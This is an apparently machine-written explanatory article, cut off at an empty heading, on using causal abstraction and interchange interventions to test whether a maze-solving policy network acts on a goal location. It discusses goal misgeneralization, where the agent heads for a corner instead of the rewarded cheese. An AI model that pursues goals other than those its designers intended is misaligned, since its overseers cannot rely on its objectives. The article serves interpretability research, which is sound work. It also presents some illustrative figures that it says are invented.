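# Testing whether a policy network acts on a goal location: causal abstraction and interchange interventions

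## What does it mean to say that a network acts on a goal location?

A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation, such as a picture of a game, and returns probabilities over the actions an agent could take next. People who watch such an agent often say that it picks its moves to reach a goal location. This description is useful for predicting moves in layouts that nobody has tried yet, but it may not match the computation inside the network. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a small model with a few named variables correctly describes a much larger system, provides a way to test whether it does. In the accompanying experiment, called an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces some of the numbers inside the network with numbers from a different run and checks whether the action changes as the small model predicts.

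### The maze network

For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play a simple maze game in which the agent is a mouse and the target is a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the network's internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The game generates its mazes on a 25×25 grid and pads the smaller ones with wall. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two open squares.

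At every time step the network receives an observation, a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze, and returns a probability for each of five actions (up, right, down, left, do nothing). This mapping from observations to action probabilities is the policy. An episode is one run through one maze. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of +10.

The maze network has about 3.5 million parameters, the adjustable weights that training sets, and 15 convolutional layers. A layer is a stage of the computation that takes the numbers from the previous stage and produces new ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so its output is a stack of grids, each roughly a map of where some pattern occurs. Each grid is called a channel, and each number in a grid is called an activation. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16,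 or 32,768 activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every new picture. A forward pass is one complete calculation, from picture to action probabilities.

This network has no memory, so at each step it has to compute anything it uses about the cheese from the current picture alone. A claim that the network acts on a goal location is therefore a claim about a single forward pass, and testing it doesn't require tracking an intention through time.

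Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, each on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million time steps. For network number *n*, the cheese always lay in the top-right *n*×*n* squares of the maze during training. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with *n* = 5. The cheese was restricted to this region so that going to the cheese and going to the top right would require nearly the same moves during training, and reward would do little to favour one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a rebuilt version of the game, traces the design to a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

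At test time the cheese can be anywhere. The mouse sometimes walks to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead, and in certain mazes ends up at neither. Langosco and colleagues introduced the case as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They distinguish the intended objective (the cheese) from the behavioural objective, which the agent's conduct appears to serve. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, without making any claim about what the 32,768 activations are doing. The methods described here try to find that out.

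### The agent model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Removing a bulb sets its variable to "off". Whether the room is light still follows from the same rule, and now depends on the other bulb and the window.

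The simplest model of the mouse as an agent has four variables:

```
maze            = the layout of walls in the picture
agent position  = the mouse's square in the picture
goal location   = the cheese's square in the picture
action          = f(maze, agent position, goal location)
```

Here *f* stands for route-finding. Because the mazes have no loops, the simplest version of *f* is "take the first step on the only direct path from the agent's position to the goal location". The network returns probabilities, so one can compare its most probable action with the model's output.

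The third line is doubtful because the mouse doesn't always go to the cheese, as it would if the goal location were always the cheese's square. One could replace the line with "the top-right corner", or with a rule that picks the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The fourth line stays the same in each case. So the model could be accurate in describing the network as acting on a goal location, even if nobody yet knows how the network computes that location.

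Suppose the mouse stands at a fork, with the cheese down the left branch and the corner down the right. If the goal location is the cheese's square, the model's action is "left". If we set the goal location to the corner and keep everything else the same, including the cheese in the picture, the model's action becomes "right". This differs from moving the cheese, which changes the observation and requires only a level editor. To set the goal location in the network without changing the observation, an experimenter has to find something inside the network that corresponds to that variable, and it may not exist.

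The goal variable holds only a location, and the action depends on that location. One could equally call the variable the network's estimate of where the cheese is, and reserve "goal" for whatever makes the mouse approach cheese at all. A model with one variable for both cannot distinguish them. From here on, "goal location" means only the location that *f* takes as input, and does not imply that the network wants or plans anything.

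### Dependence, decodability and use

"The network acts on a goal location" runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Dependence: the action depends on where the goal is. If someone moves the cheese and keeps the rest of the maze, the action changes, at least in some positions.
- Decodability: the goal's location can be worked out from the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict the location from the activations.
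- Use: the network chooses its action by means of that encoded location.

The cheese's location is easy to decode because the cheese is visible in the image. A good enough probe could find it in the raw pixels, before the network has computed anything. A probe that succeeds on an early layer may therefore show little more than that the layer still contains that part of the image.

A network's actions can depend on where the cheese is even if no set of its activations stands for the cheese's location in general. There are only five actions but up to several hundred squares where the cheese could be, and at a fork the right next step depends only on which branch the cheese is on. A network could therefore respond sensibly when the cheese moves by using a large stock of local patterns, such as "cheese just beyond a gap on the left, so go left".

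Dependence and decodability together don't establish use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. A network adds three numbers using three internal units. The first unit computes the sum of the first two inputs, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the third input. The output is the value of the second unit, and the other two have output weights of zero. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The output depends on the sum of the first two numbers, and a probe can read that sum off the first unit without error. But if the first unit is overwritten with 9, or any other value, the output is still 6, so the network doesn't use the information in that unit.

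The same could happen in the maze. The picture is a common cause of the activations that a probe reads and of the action, which it may produce by another path. We would therefore expect the two to be correlated even if the activations that encode the location had no effect on the action.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence of this kind by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from associations, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a particular case. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the effect under the conditions tested, but doesn't show that anyone has found *the* mechanism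 of refusal. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, make a similar distinction between a probe, which establishes that a property is present, and a causal claim, which concerns whether the network uses it.

Evidence that the maze network uses a goal location therefore has to come from changing its activations. The change has to produce the particular action that the agent model predicts, not just a different action, because damaging almost any part of a network can change what it does.

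### Two routes to the same action

Causal abstraction turns that requirement into a condition relating the two models. Suppose we choose a new square for the goal. We can set the goal location in the agent model to that square and read off the action. We can also change the activations that supposedly carry the goal location to represent the same square, finish the network's forward pass, and read off its action. The agent model is an abstraction of the network, with respect to the goal variable, if these two routes always lead to the same action. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the underlying idea with a similar picture of two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result.

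Nobody knows in advance which activation values would represent a given square, so the interchange intervention copies them from a forward pass on another maze where the goal is at that square.

Addition shows how strict the condition is. Geiger and colleagues consider a causal model that adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z* to the result. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, but the intermediate sum is set to the value it would have for 4, 5 and 6, the model outputs (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If a network stores the intermediate sum at some location, then copying the activations at that location from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should also give 12, and the network should match the model for every other pair of input triples. The three-unit network above fails this test with its first unit as that location, because it still returns 6.

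The condition also lets the activations at the chosen location vary with things that the high-level variable ignores, as they nearly always will in a densely connected network. Geiger and colleagues count this leniency as an advantage. For example, activations that carry the goal location in the maze might also shift a little with the walls. These shifts don't count against the hypothesis as long as they don't affect the action. This is why a model with four variables can be a true account of a network with millions of parameters, rather than only an approximation.

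### Where the idea came from

The theory began outside neural network research. Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system, such as a gas modelled as some 10²² molecules per litre and the same gas modelled by its temperature and pressure. They answered that the two models should predict the same effects of interventions. They also describe a case that fails this test. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that raised it by diet gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so raising the total has no single effect. A goal variable can have the same problem. If two internal states both count as "goal at this square" but lead to different actions in the same maze and position, the variable combines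 states that have different effects on the network's behaviour.

Beckers and Halpern thought the 2017 definition too permissive. It has one map from detailed states to high-level states and a separate map for interventions. The freedom to choose the second map can hide real differences between the models, as can a convenient choice of probabilities. In their stricter version, the map between states determines the map between interventions. In the maze, a researcher who had said which activations mean "goal at this square" would also have defined how to set the goal there, and couldn't later choose a different edit just because it sends the mouse the right way.

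The strictest notion in their paper is constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into separate groups and matches each high-level variable to its own group. One of their examples replaces 99 individual voters with the vote totals of three blocs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the field and as especially useful for AI models. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had already applied it to AI models in 2021. They wrote a causal model of how a language network might judge whether one sentence follows from another, searched for activations that matched its variables, and tested each match by swapping activations between inputs.

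Requiring a separate group of activations for each variable proved too restrictive, because a network may spread one variable over many activations that also carry others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to cover such cases, so a goal location could be a pattern across several channels without having a channel to itself. They also point out that neural networks suit this kind of test well, because researchers can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them. With weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure only some of the small-scale variables and can set very few of them.

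## What can an agent's behaviour alone show about its goal?

Before researchers look inside a network, they need a model of the agent worth testing, and they usually get one by watching the agent. Behaviour alone can rule out some goals, but it can't show whether the network computes a goal location, even if the observer watches the agent in every possible maze.

### Fitting an agent model from outside

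The basic experiment, a behavioural counterfactual, is to move the goal, keep everything else the same, and record what the agent does. In the maze, an observer fixes the walls and the mouse's square, puts the cheese on one open square after another, and records the network's most probable action. The observer then compares these actions with each candidate model's predictions, keeps the model that matches the network's actions most often, and tests it on mazes not used to choose it.

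A model of the mouse's goal can predict many of its moves correctly and still be wrong. Suppose the mouse stands at a fork, with 30 open squares down the left branch and 50 down the right, where the top-right corner also lies, and the cheese is placed on each square in turn. A model that takes the cheese's square as the goal location predicts "left" for 30 placements and "right" for 50, while a model that takes the corner as the goal location predicts "right" for all 80. A mouse that always heads for the corner would therefore match the cheese model's predictions in 50 of the 80 placements. The two models make different predictions only for the 30 placements on the left, so only those can be used to distinguish them.

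### When the mouse reaches the cheese

Mini and colleagues chose their test mazes with this problem in mind. They define a decision square as the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. Some mazes have none, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. They ran the network they mainly studied once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those where the cheese lay in the top-right 5×5 squares, as it had in training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

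The simplest agent model, in which the mouse always heads for the cheese, also scores 71.4%. To improve on it, Mini and colleagues tested eleven features of a maze as predictors of whether the mouse will reach the cheese. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the grid. Six of the features beat 71.4% on their own, and the best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, reached 77.5%.

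These six features are strongly correlated, since cheese that is far from the corner in a straight line is usually many steps away too. When features are correlated, a regression can give the same feature a positive weight in one sample and a negative weight in the next. Mini and colleagues therefore refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the features. They report that the weights of three features never changed sign, and they kept those three.

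The final model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

```
score     = 1.355 − 1.405·A − 0.577·B − 0.516·C
P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| B: steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| C: straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

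With all three distances as features, the model correctly predicts the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, averaged over ten splits that each hold back a fifth of the data. It makes a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting cheese. Adding the other three features raises its accuracy only to 84.1%.

The weights only make sense for rescaled distances, because with raw distances of several squares the formula would give a near-zero probability of reaching the cheese almost everywhere. If the unit is one standard deviation, the formula gives the mouse a 0.79 probability of reaching the cheese in a maze where all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one unit further from the corner, with B and C unchanged, lowers that probability to 0.49. However, Mini and colleagues rely on the signs of the weights and put little trust in their sizes.

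Even the sign of C's weight is uncertain. Mini and colleagues infer from this feature that seeing cheese nearby in the picture makes the mouse go for it, although an efficient route-finder's choice would depend only on the number of steps. But C has a positive weight, 0.523, in their regression on six features. They also repeated the three-feature regression on 13 networks, trained with the cheese in regions ranging from 3×3 to 15×15. C had a weight of zero in three of these networks and a positive weight in one, while A and B had negative weights in all 13. They say they are more cautious about C than about B.

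The regression also doesn't establish that any of the three is a cause, because it compares different mazes, and mazes with distant cheese may differ in other ways that affect the network. A co-author, monte m, noted online that the link between the cheese's offset from the corner and the mouse finding it is non-linear and gives no direct evidence of causality. The closest thing to a controlled test is a pair of mazes in which A and C are equal but one has a longer path to the cheese, and the network is far less likely to pursue the cheese in that one. But lengthening a path means moving walls, so even this comparison changes more than one thing in the image.

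### A model with a switch

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the maze. One can write the simplest version of this as an agent model with a switch:

```
switch        = "cheese" if P(cheese) > 0.5, otherwise "corner"
goal location = the cheese's square   if switch = "cheese"
                the top-right corner  if switch = "corner"
action        = f(maze, agent position, goal location)
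```

The switch model predicts every move, whereas the statistics behind it predict only how a whole run ends. Because the network has no memory, it can't choose a destination at the fork and stick to it. It would have to work out the switch again from each new picture, including where the decision square is. A version that measured distances from the mouse's current square would be easier to compute, but the switch could then flip halfway down a branch and send the mouse back. Recording individual moves would show which version fits better.

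Calling the other goal "corner" is also a guess, because the regression only separates runs that reach the cheese from runs that don't. A mouse that misses the cheese sometimes doesn't reach the corner either. In their online account, Mini and colleagues say they first dismissed these runs as exceptions because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. They now think the agent's goals are richer than those two. The model would need another line to represent a third destination, or a corner goal that stops short of the corner.

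The switch also makes behavioural counterfactuals harder to interpret, because moving the cheese can change both the cheese's square and the setting of the switch. If the cheese moves deeper into the left branch and the mouse changes from going left to going right, that contradicts the plain cheese model, but the switch model can explain it. A sufficiently flexible switch could explain any wrong prediction, so the observer has to fix the switch's rule on one set of mazes and test it on another.

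### Learning causal models from episodes

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced action influence models, which are causal models of agents that don't start from a goal location. They are used to answer questions such as "why did the agent do that?" and "why didn't it do something else?". A person draws a graph with arrows from each variable in the game to the variables it affects, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. A regression on the agent's experience during training then estimates the size of each effect.

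In one example, an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II builds supply depots when it could have built barracks. The explanation gives the difference between the two actions' paths through the graph to the reward: the agent has too few supply depots and needs more to destroy enemy units and buildings. The "goal" here is whatever variable leads directly into the reward. That variable comes from a person's knowledge of the game, so finding it in the explanation is not evidence of what the network represents.

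Madumal and colleagues' causal models predicted the agent's next action with up to 94.7% accuracy in StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, because the method couldn't properly handle its continuous actions. In a study, 120 people watched the StarCraft II agent and then predicted its next moves. Those who saw the causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who saw only the video. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 extension that handles continuous actions and doesn't require the causal structure to be specified in advance.

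In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also do without the hand-drawn graph, and learn the high-level variable itself. They run a trained policy and add a small random amount to each action before the environment receives it. Over many episodes, this shows how departures from the policy's choices change the total reward. They then compress each episode into two numbers, the total reward *Y* and a learned summary *Z* of the states and actions, which is supposed to be the cause of *Y*. A second learned map turns all the random changes made during an episode into a single change to *Z*.

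Kekić and colleagues choose both maps for interventional consistency, which is close to the two-routes condition of causal abstraction. One route is to change the actions in a real episode and then summarise the episode as *Y* and *Z*. The other is to summarise the changes first and apply the result to the small model. Both routes should give the same distribution of *Y* and *Z*. Exact agreement is often impossible, so training reduces the average difference between the two distributions. For a class of systems in which noise adds to the variables, they prove that any exact solution is unique apart from its scale and an added constant. They show that an exact solution exists for a narrower class only. To keep *Z* readable, they build it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, which they can plot as a heat map.

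The method revealed faults that could not be seen from the average reward. One policy had learned to swing a pendulum upright, and it did better when the pendulum started on the right, even though the task is mirror-symmetric. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the work, reports mean rewards of −28.01 from the right and −30.38 from the left. Another policy let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the learned map correctly indicated which direction of extra torque would prevent this. For a simulated robot arm playing table tennis, *Z* linked high reward to swinging back before the ball arrived, and low reward to swinging forward too early. It also marked balls towards the outer edge of the table as harder to return, consistent with the positions of 400 balls that the robot had missed.

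The method doesn't use activations. Its detailed causal model contains only states, actions and rewards, and the network appears only as the rule that maps states to actions. A different network that gave the same actions in every state would produce the same distribution of episodes, and the method would learn the same *Z*. *Z* also explains reward, whereas a goal variable has to explain action. In the maze, the method might well find that reward drops when the cheese is far from the corner. This would help to predict failures, but it wouldn't show where the mouse was heading when it missed the cheese.

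### When behaviour refutes a goal model

Moving the target and watching the agent can be enough to reject a goal model. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used a version that others had fine-tuned on simulated tabletop tasks. In one task, the instruction tells the robot to put a named fruit on a plate. The researchers kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of that fruit and another object before the robot started.

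If the policy's goal location were the current position of the named fruit, the robot would reach for the fruit's new position after it was moved. The robot grasped the moved fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes, and Bhardwaj and colleagues report that it reached for the original location in the rest. In a companion test, they left the objects in place and changed the fruit named in the instruction. The robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

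Bhardwaj and colleagues treat 3 out of 18 as a lower bound, because their automatic measure gives the same score for reaching for the wrong object as for reaching for the right one but failing to grasp it. With such a small sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 4% to 41%. But even 41% would be far too low for a policy that reliably heads for the named fruit, and we can see this from behaviour alone.

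The swap rules out a particular rule for setting the goal location. The policy might still store a location and steer towards it, but the location would be where the fruit usually lay in training. Or it might replay a familiar sequence of movements without representing any destination. An experimenter could help distinguish these possibilities with more behavioural tests, such as starting the arm from an unusual position. A policy that steers towards a fixed place should correct for the new start, while one that replays a sequence would end up somewhere else.

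Similarly, Mini and colleagues found that the two maze networks trained with the cheese in the top-right 1×1 or 2×2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. The cheese model therefore fails for those networks across most of the maze.

### Same actions, different computation

Even if the agent model passes every behavioural test, we still don't know how the network produces the actions. For example, a corridor of five squares with a mouse on one and cheese on another gives 20 possible pictures, and the right action is always to step towards the cheese. Two networks could solve this task as follows.

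- The coordinate network has one unit that holds the number of the cheese's square and another that holds the number of the mouse's square. It outputs "right" if the cheese's number is larger and "left" otherwise.
- The lookup network has 20 units. Each responds to exactly one picture and triggers the correct action for it.

The networks choose the same action for all 20 pictures. Every behavioural experiment in the corridor shows the networks one or more of these pictures, so no such experiment can distinguish the two networks. Yet only the coordinate network acts on a goal location. If the mouse is on square 3 and the cheese is on square 5, setting its cheese unit to 1 changes the action from "right" to "left". The lookup network has no unit that encodes the cheese's square separately from the mouse's.

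The real maze network can't plausibly be a lookup table, because there are far more combinations of walls, mouse and cheese than it could store. Competent behaviour in unfamiliar mazes is therefore good evidence against pure memorisation, but it is much weaker evidence for a stored goal location, since local patterns could also carry over to new mazes. An observer may reasonably favour the goal model because it seems simpler, but that choice relies on an assumption about what kinds of computation training tends to produce.

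Geiger and colleagues put the point in causal terms. The behaviour of a network is just a function from inputs to outputs, so a causal model with two variables, an input and an output that depends on it, can represent it completely. The agent model has more variables, but they disappear once one substitutes one rule into another:

```
goal location = g(picture)
action        = f(maze, agent position, goal location)

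therefore     action = h(picture)
```

The maze and the agent's position also come from the picture, so a single function *h* maps the picture to an action. If an observer scores the model only by its actions, the score depends only on *h*. Any other way of splitting *h* into steps, with or without a goal location, gets the same score. So no matter how accurately the switch model predicts the mouse's choices, its accuracy can't show that the network contains a switch.

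Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with LIME, a popular method that explains a complex model's output by fitting a simpler model to its outputs on similar inputs. The simpler model may have its own structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, but LIME's only test of it is how closely its outputs match the complex model's. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but have different internals. This is a serious limitation for someone asking how a network gets from input to output, though LIME's proponents regard it as an advantage because the method works on any kind of model.

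### Predicting behaviour in new environments

In the corridor, the observer could try every picture. In practice, observers see an agent in some environments and want to know what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can infer in this situation. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where people have watched it.

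Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, and blood pressure takes one of two values. Two of the types naturally have the value 1. Now the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nobody has observed how the other three types respond to treatment at that value, and the AI's world model could fill the gap in different ways. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observed so far:

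| Success rate when the drug sets blood pressure to 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World model M | 20% | 80% |
| World model M̂ | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model M will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model M̂ will choose treatment 0. Past behaviour cannot show which model the AI has.

Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in the new environment. This condition is easier to meet if the value the intervention sets was already common in the observed data. Watching the agent in more environments tightens the bounds further. But if the observer knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, they can't rule out any decision from past behaviour. Even in a familiar environment, an observer can't infer some of the agent's beliefs. For example, they can never conclude from behaviour that the agent means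 to be unfair, in the sense that it expects the same person would have had a different outcome if they had belonged to another group.

A wider range of environments helps with the maze network, because mazes with the cheese far from the corner distinguish the cheese model from the corner model. But no environment can distinguish the two corridor networks, because they behave the same in all of them. Telling them apart requires changing the numbers inside them. Bellot and colleagues use the world model only as a mathematical description that tracks the agent's behaviour, and make no claim about the agent's architecture.

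## How is a goal swapped between two episodes, and how is the result scored?

Researchers can distinguish the coordinate network from the lookup network by copying activations from one run into another. They pick two episodes with the goal in different places. The base episode provides the picture the network has to act on. The source episode provides new values for the activations that supposedly carry the goal location.

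### The swap, step by step

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a few channels in the maze network carry the goal location. The interchange intervention then has five steps:

1. Run the network on the source picture and store the values of the chosen activations.
2. Run the network on the base picture as far as the layer that contains them.
3. Overwrite the chosen activations with the stored values, and leave the rest of the layer alone.
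4. Finish the forward pass, so that every later layer works from the altered values.
5. Read off the action.

Separately, the experimenter works out the agent model's action by applying the route-finding rule *f* to the maze and agent position from the base picture and the goal location from the source picture. The source's goal location must be an open square in the base maze, or *f* has no route to find. The swap counts as a success if the network's action matches the agent model's.

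In the corridor, the base picture has the mouse on square 3 and the cheese on square 5, and the source picture has the mouse on square 1 and the cheese on square 2. The correct action is "right" in both. After the swap, the mouse is still on square 3 but its goal is on square 2, so the agent model predicts "left". The coordinate network passes this test because its cheese unit now holds 2 while its mouse unit still holds 3. The lookup network fails whichever of its 20 units the experimenter copies, because only two of them are ever active in these runs, one for each picture, and both trigger "right".

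The experimenter also has to leave part of the layer unchanged. If each layer receives input only from the one before it, overwriting a whole layer makes the network output the source's action, whatever the base picture contains. A change in action would then not be evidence of a goal variable.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The base prompt is to name the month two months after April (June), and the source prompt is to name the month six months after October (April). If the swapped activations carry only the starting month, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October and is not the correct answer to either prompt.

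Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, write the two sides of the comparison in parallel. Adapted to the maze, their notation looks like this:

```
network:      N(b; H ← H(s))
agent model:  A(b; G ← G(s)) = f(maze(b), position(b), G(s))
```

Here *b* and *s* are the base and source pictures, *H* is the set of chosen activations, *G* is the goal location, and the arrow means "set to". Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the two sides agree:

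```
IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[ N(bᵢ; H ← H(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; G ← G(sᵢ)) ]
```

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over *n* pairs. No published study appears to report an IIA for a goal location in a reinforcement-learning policy, so the maze scores below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

The 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues has an all-or-nothing version of the claim and a graded one. Like the 2017 definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, both use a map τ from the network's states to the agent model's, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the agent model. The exact claim is the two-routes condition in symbols:

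```
τ(network after I) = agent model after ω(I),   for every intervention I that ω covers
```

Because the claim covers every intervention, one mismatch refutes it. If a swap sends the mouse left when the agent model predicts "right", the network doesn't exactly implement that agent model in those activations. The mismatch doesn't show whether the experimenter chose the wrong activations or the wrong rule *f*.

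An experimenter can sometimes refute the exact claim without any swaps. The activation values that stand for "goal at this square" are those the network produces when the goal is there. If two pictures with different goal locations produce identical values in the chosen activations, those values would have to stand for both squares, so the abstraction fails, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

Proving the exact claim means checking every case, which is possible only for very small networks. Geiger and colleagues do it for a network they built by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes, drawn from three possible shapes, and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. There are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, or 531,441 combinations if each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables takes its value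 from its own source. The network agrees with the algorithm in all of them.

The maze game has far too many mazes for anyone to test every pair. If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs produced no mismatch, the experimenter could say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.3%, but wouldn't have proven that the abstraction is exact. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Interpretability at Scale* that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, while Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. These claims are compatible because the first uses an average over all combinations of inputs, and the second concerns only the pairs actually tested.

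Even a complete set of swaps would test only the activation values that real pictures produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls the relation that such a set could establish "interchange abstraction", which is constructive abstraction restricted to these values.

The graded version summarizes how well the two results agree across interventions, instead of requiring agreement for every intervention. The experimenter chooses a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 for the same output and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. If IIA is 0.97, the exact claim is false, but the agent model could still be a very good approximation. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier definition that uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average.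 If the only possible scores are "agree" and "disagree", that definition is as strict as the exact claim.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that causal abstraction theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The same activations in the same network can therefore have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on one set of pairs of episodes and a low IIA on another, so the score means little unless the researcher also describes the pairs.

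### What a swap scores if it does nothing

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 pairs, and the network's action matches the agent model's in every base episode before any swap. In 60 of the pairs, the source's goal lies in the same direction from the mouse as the base's goal, so the agent model predicts the same action after the swap. In the other 40, it predicts a different action. If swapping never changed the network's action, that action would match the prediction in 60 of the 100 pairs, so the no-effect baseline is 0.60.

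If the real swap has an IIA of 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score:

```
(0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25
```

That is much less impressive than "70% accurate" sounds. But even the corrected figure hides a lot, because very different swaps can have an IIA of 0.70:

| Swap | Correct where no change is predicted (of 60) | Correct where a change is predicted (of 40) | IIA | Average of the two rates |
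|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 60 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Mixed | 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Too broad | 30 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The weak swap usually leaves the action unchanged, perhaps because the chosen channels hold only part of the goal location. The swap that is too broad always produces the predicted change, but it also changes the action in half of the cases where the action should have stayed the same. This could happen if the chosen channels carry the mouse's position as well as the goal. The experimenter would want to add channels in the first case and remove some in the second, but the overall IIA doesn't show which is needed.

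Chang and colleagues use separate test sets in their two smaller experiments, one with pairs in which the source changes the variable (sensitivity) and one with pairs in which it doesn't (invariance). They criticise earlier work for mixing the two, since a method that has found nothing can score perfectly on a test set of mostly invariant pairs. For a goal location, the experimenter should split the pairs by whether the predicted action changes, because moving the goal further down the same branch changes the variable but not the next step.

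In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the agent or the goal in a small text grid and swapped activations in the language model that was choosing the moves. The action never changed, either in the 456 runs with a single-layer swap where it should have changed or in the 144 control runs where it should have stayed the same. The two groups need separate scores, because pooling all 600 runs would give a score of 24% even though no swap changed an action. Passing the control runs also doesn't show that a swap is precise, because a swap with no effect passes them too.

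When a swap is predicted to change the output, the experimenter can also count the predicted changes separately from other changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for language models doing arithmetic column by column. The swap was meant to change the carry and, as a result, exactly one digit of the answer. In one of the two models tested, the target digit changed in 14.1% of held-out problems, but the whole answer matched the prediction in only 12.5%. The paper also measures how often the other digits stay the same. In the maze, the experimenter would count how many of the 40 swaps led to the predicted action, how many led to some other action, and how many left the action unchanged. If many led to some other action, the swap is probably damaging the network.

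Another useful baseline is a random edit of the same size. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that added a direction associated with a particular action to a language model's activations. The model switched to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length.

Wu and colleagues asked the language model Alpaca whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four causal models of how it decides. For each causal model, they searched for a part of the activations that carried its variables, then compared the IIA from swapping that part with the IIA from swapping a randomly chosen part. The best causal model reached an IIA of 0.90 against a random baseline of about 0.50, which closes 80% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. One of the causal models they rejected reached 0.72 against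 a baseline of about 0.60, which closes only 30%. The baselines differ because a swap changes the predicted answer more often under some causal models than under others.

### What counts as the same action

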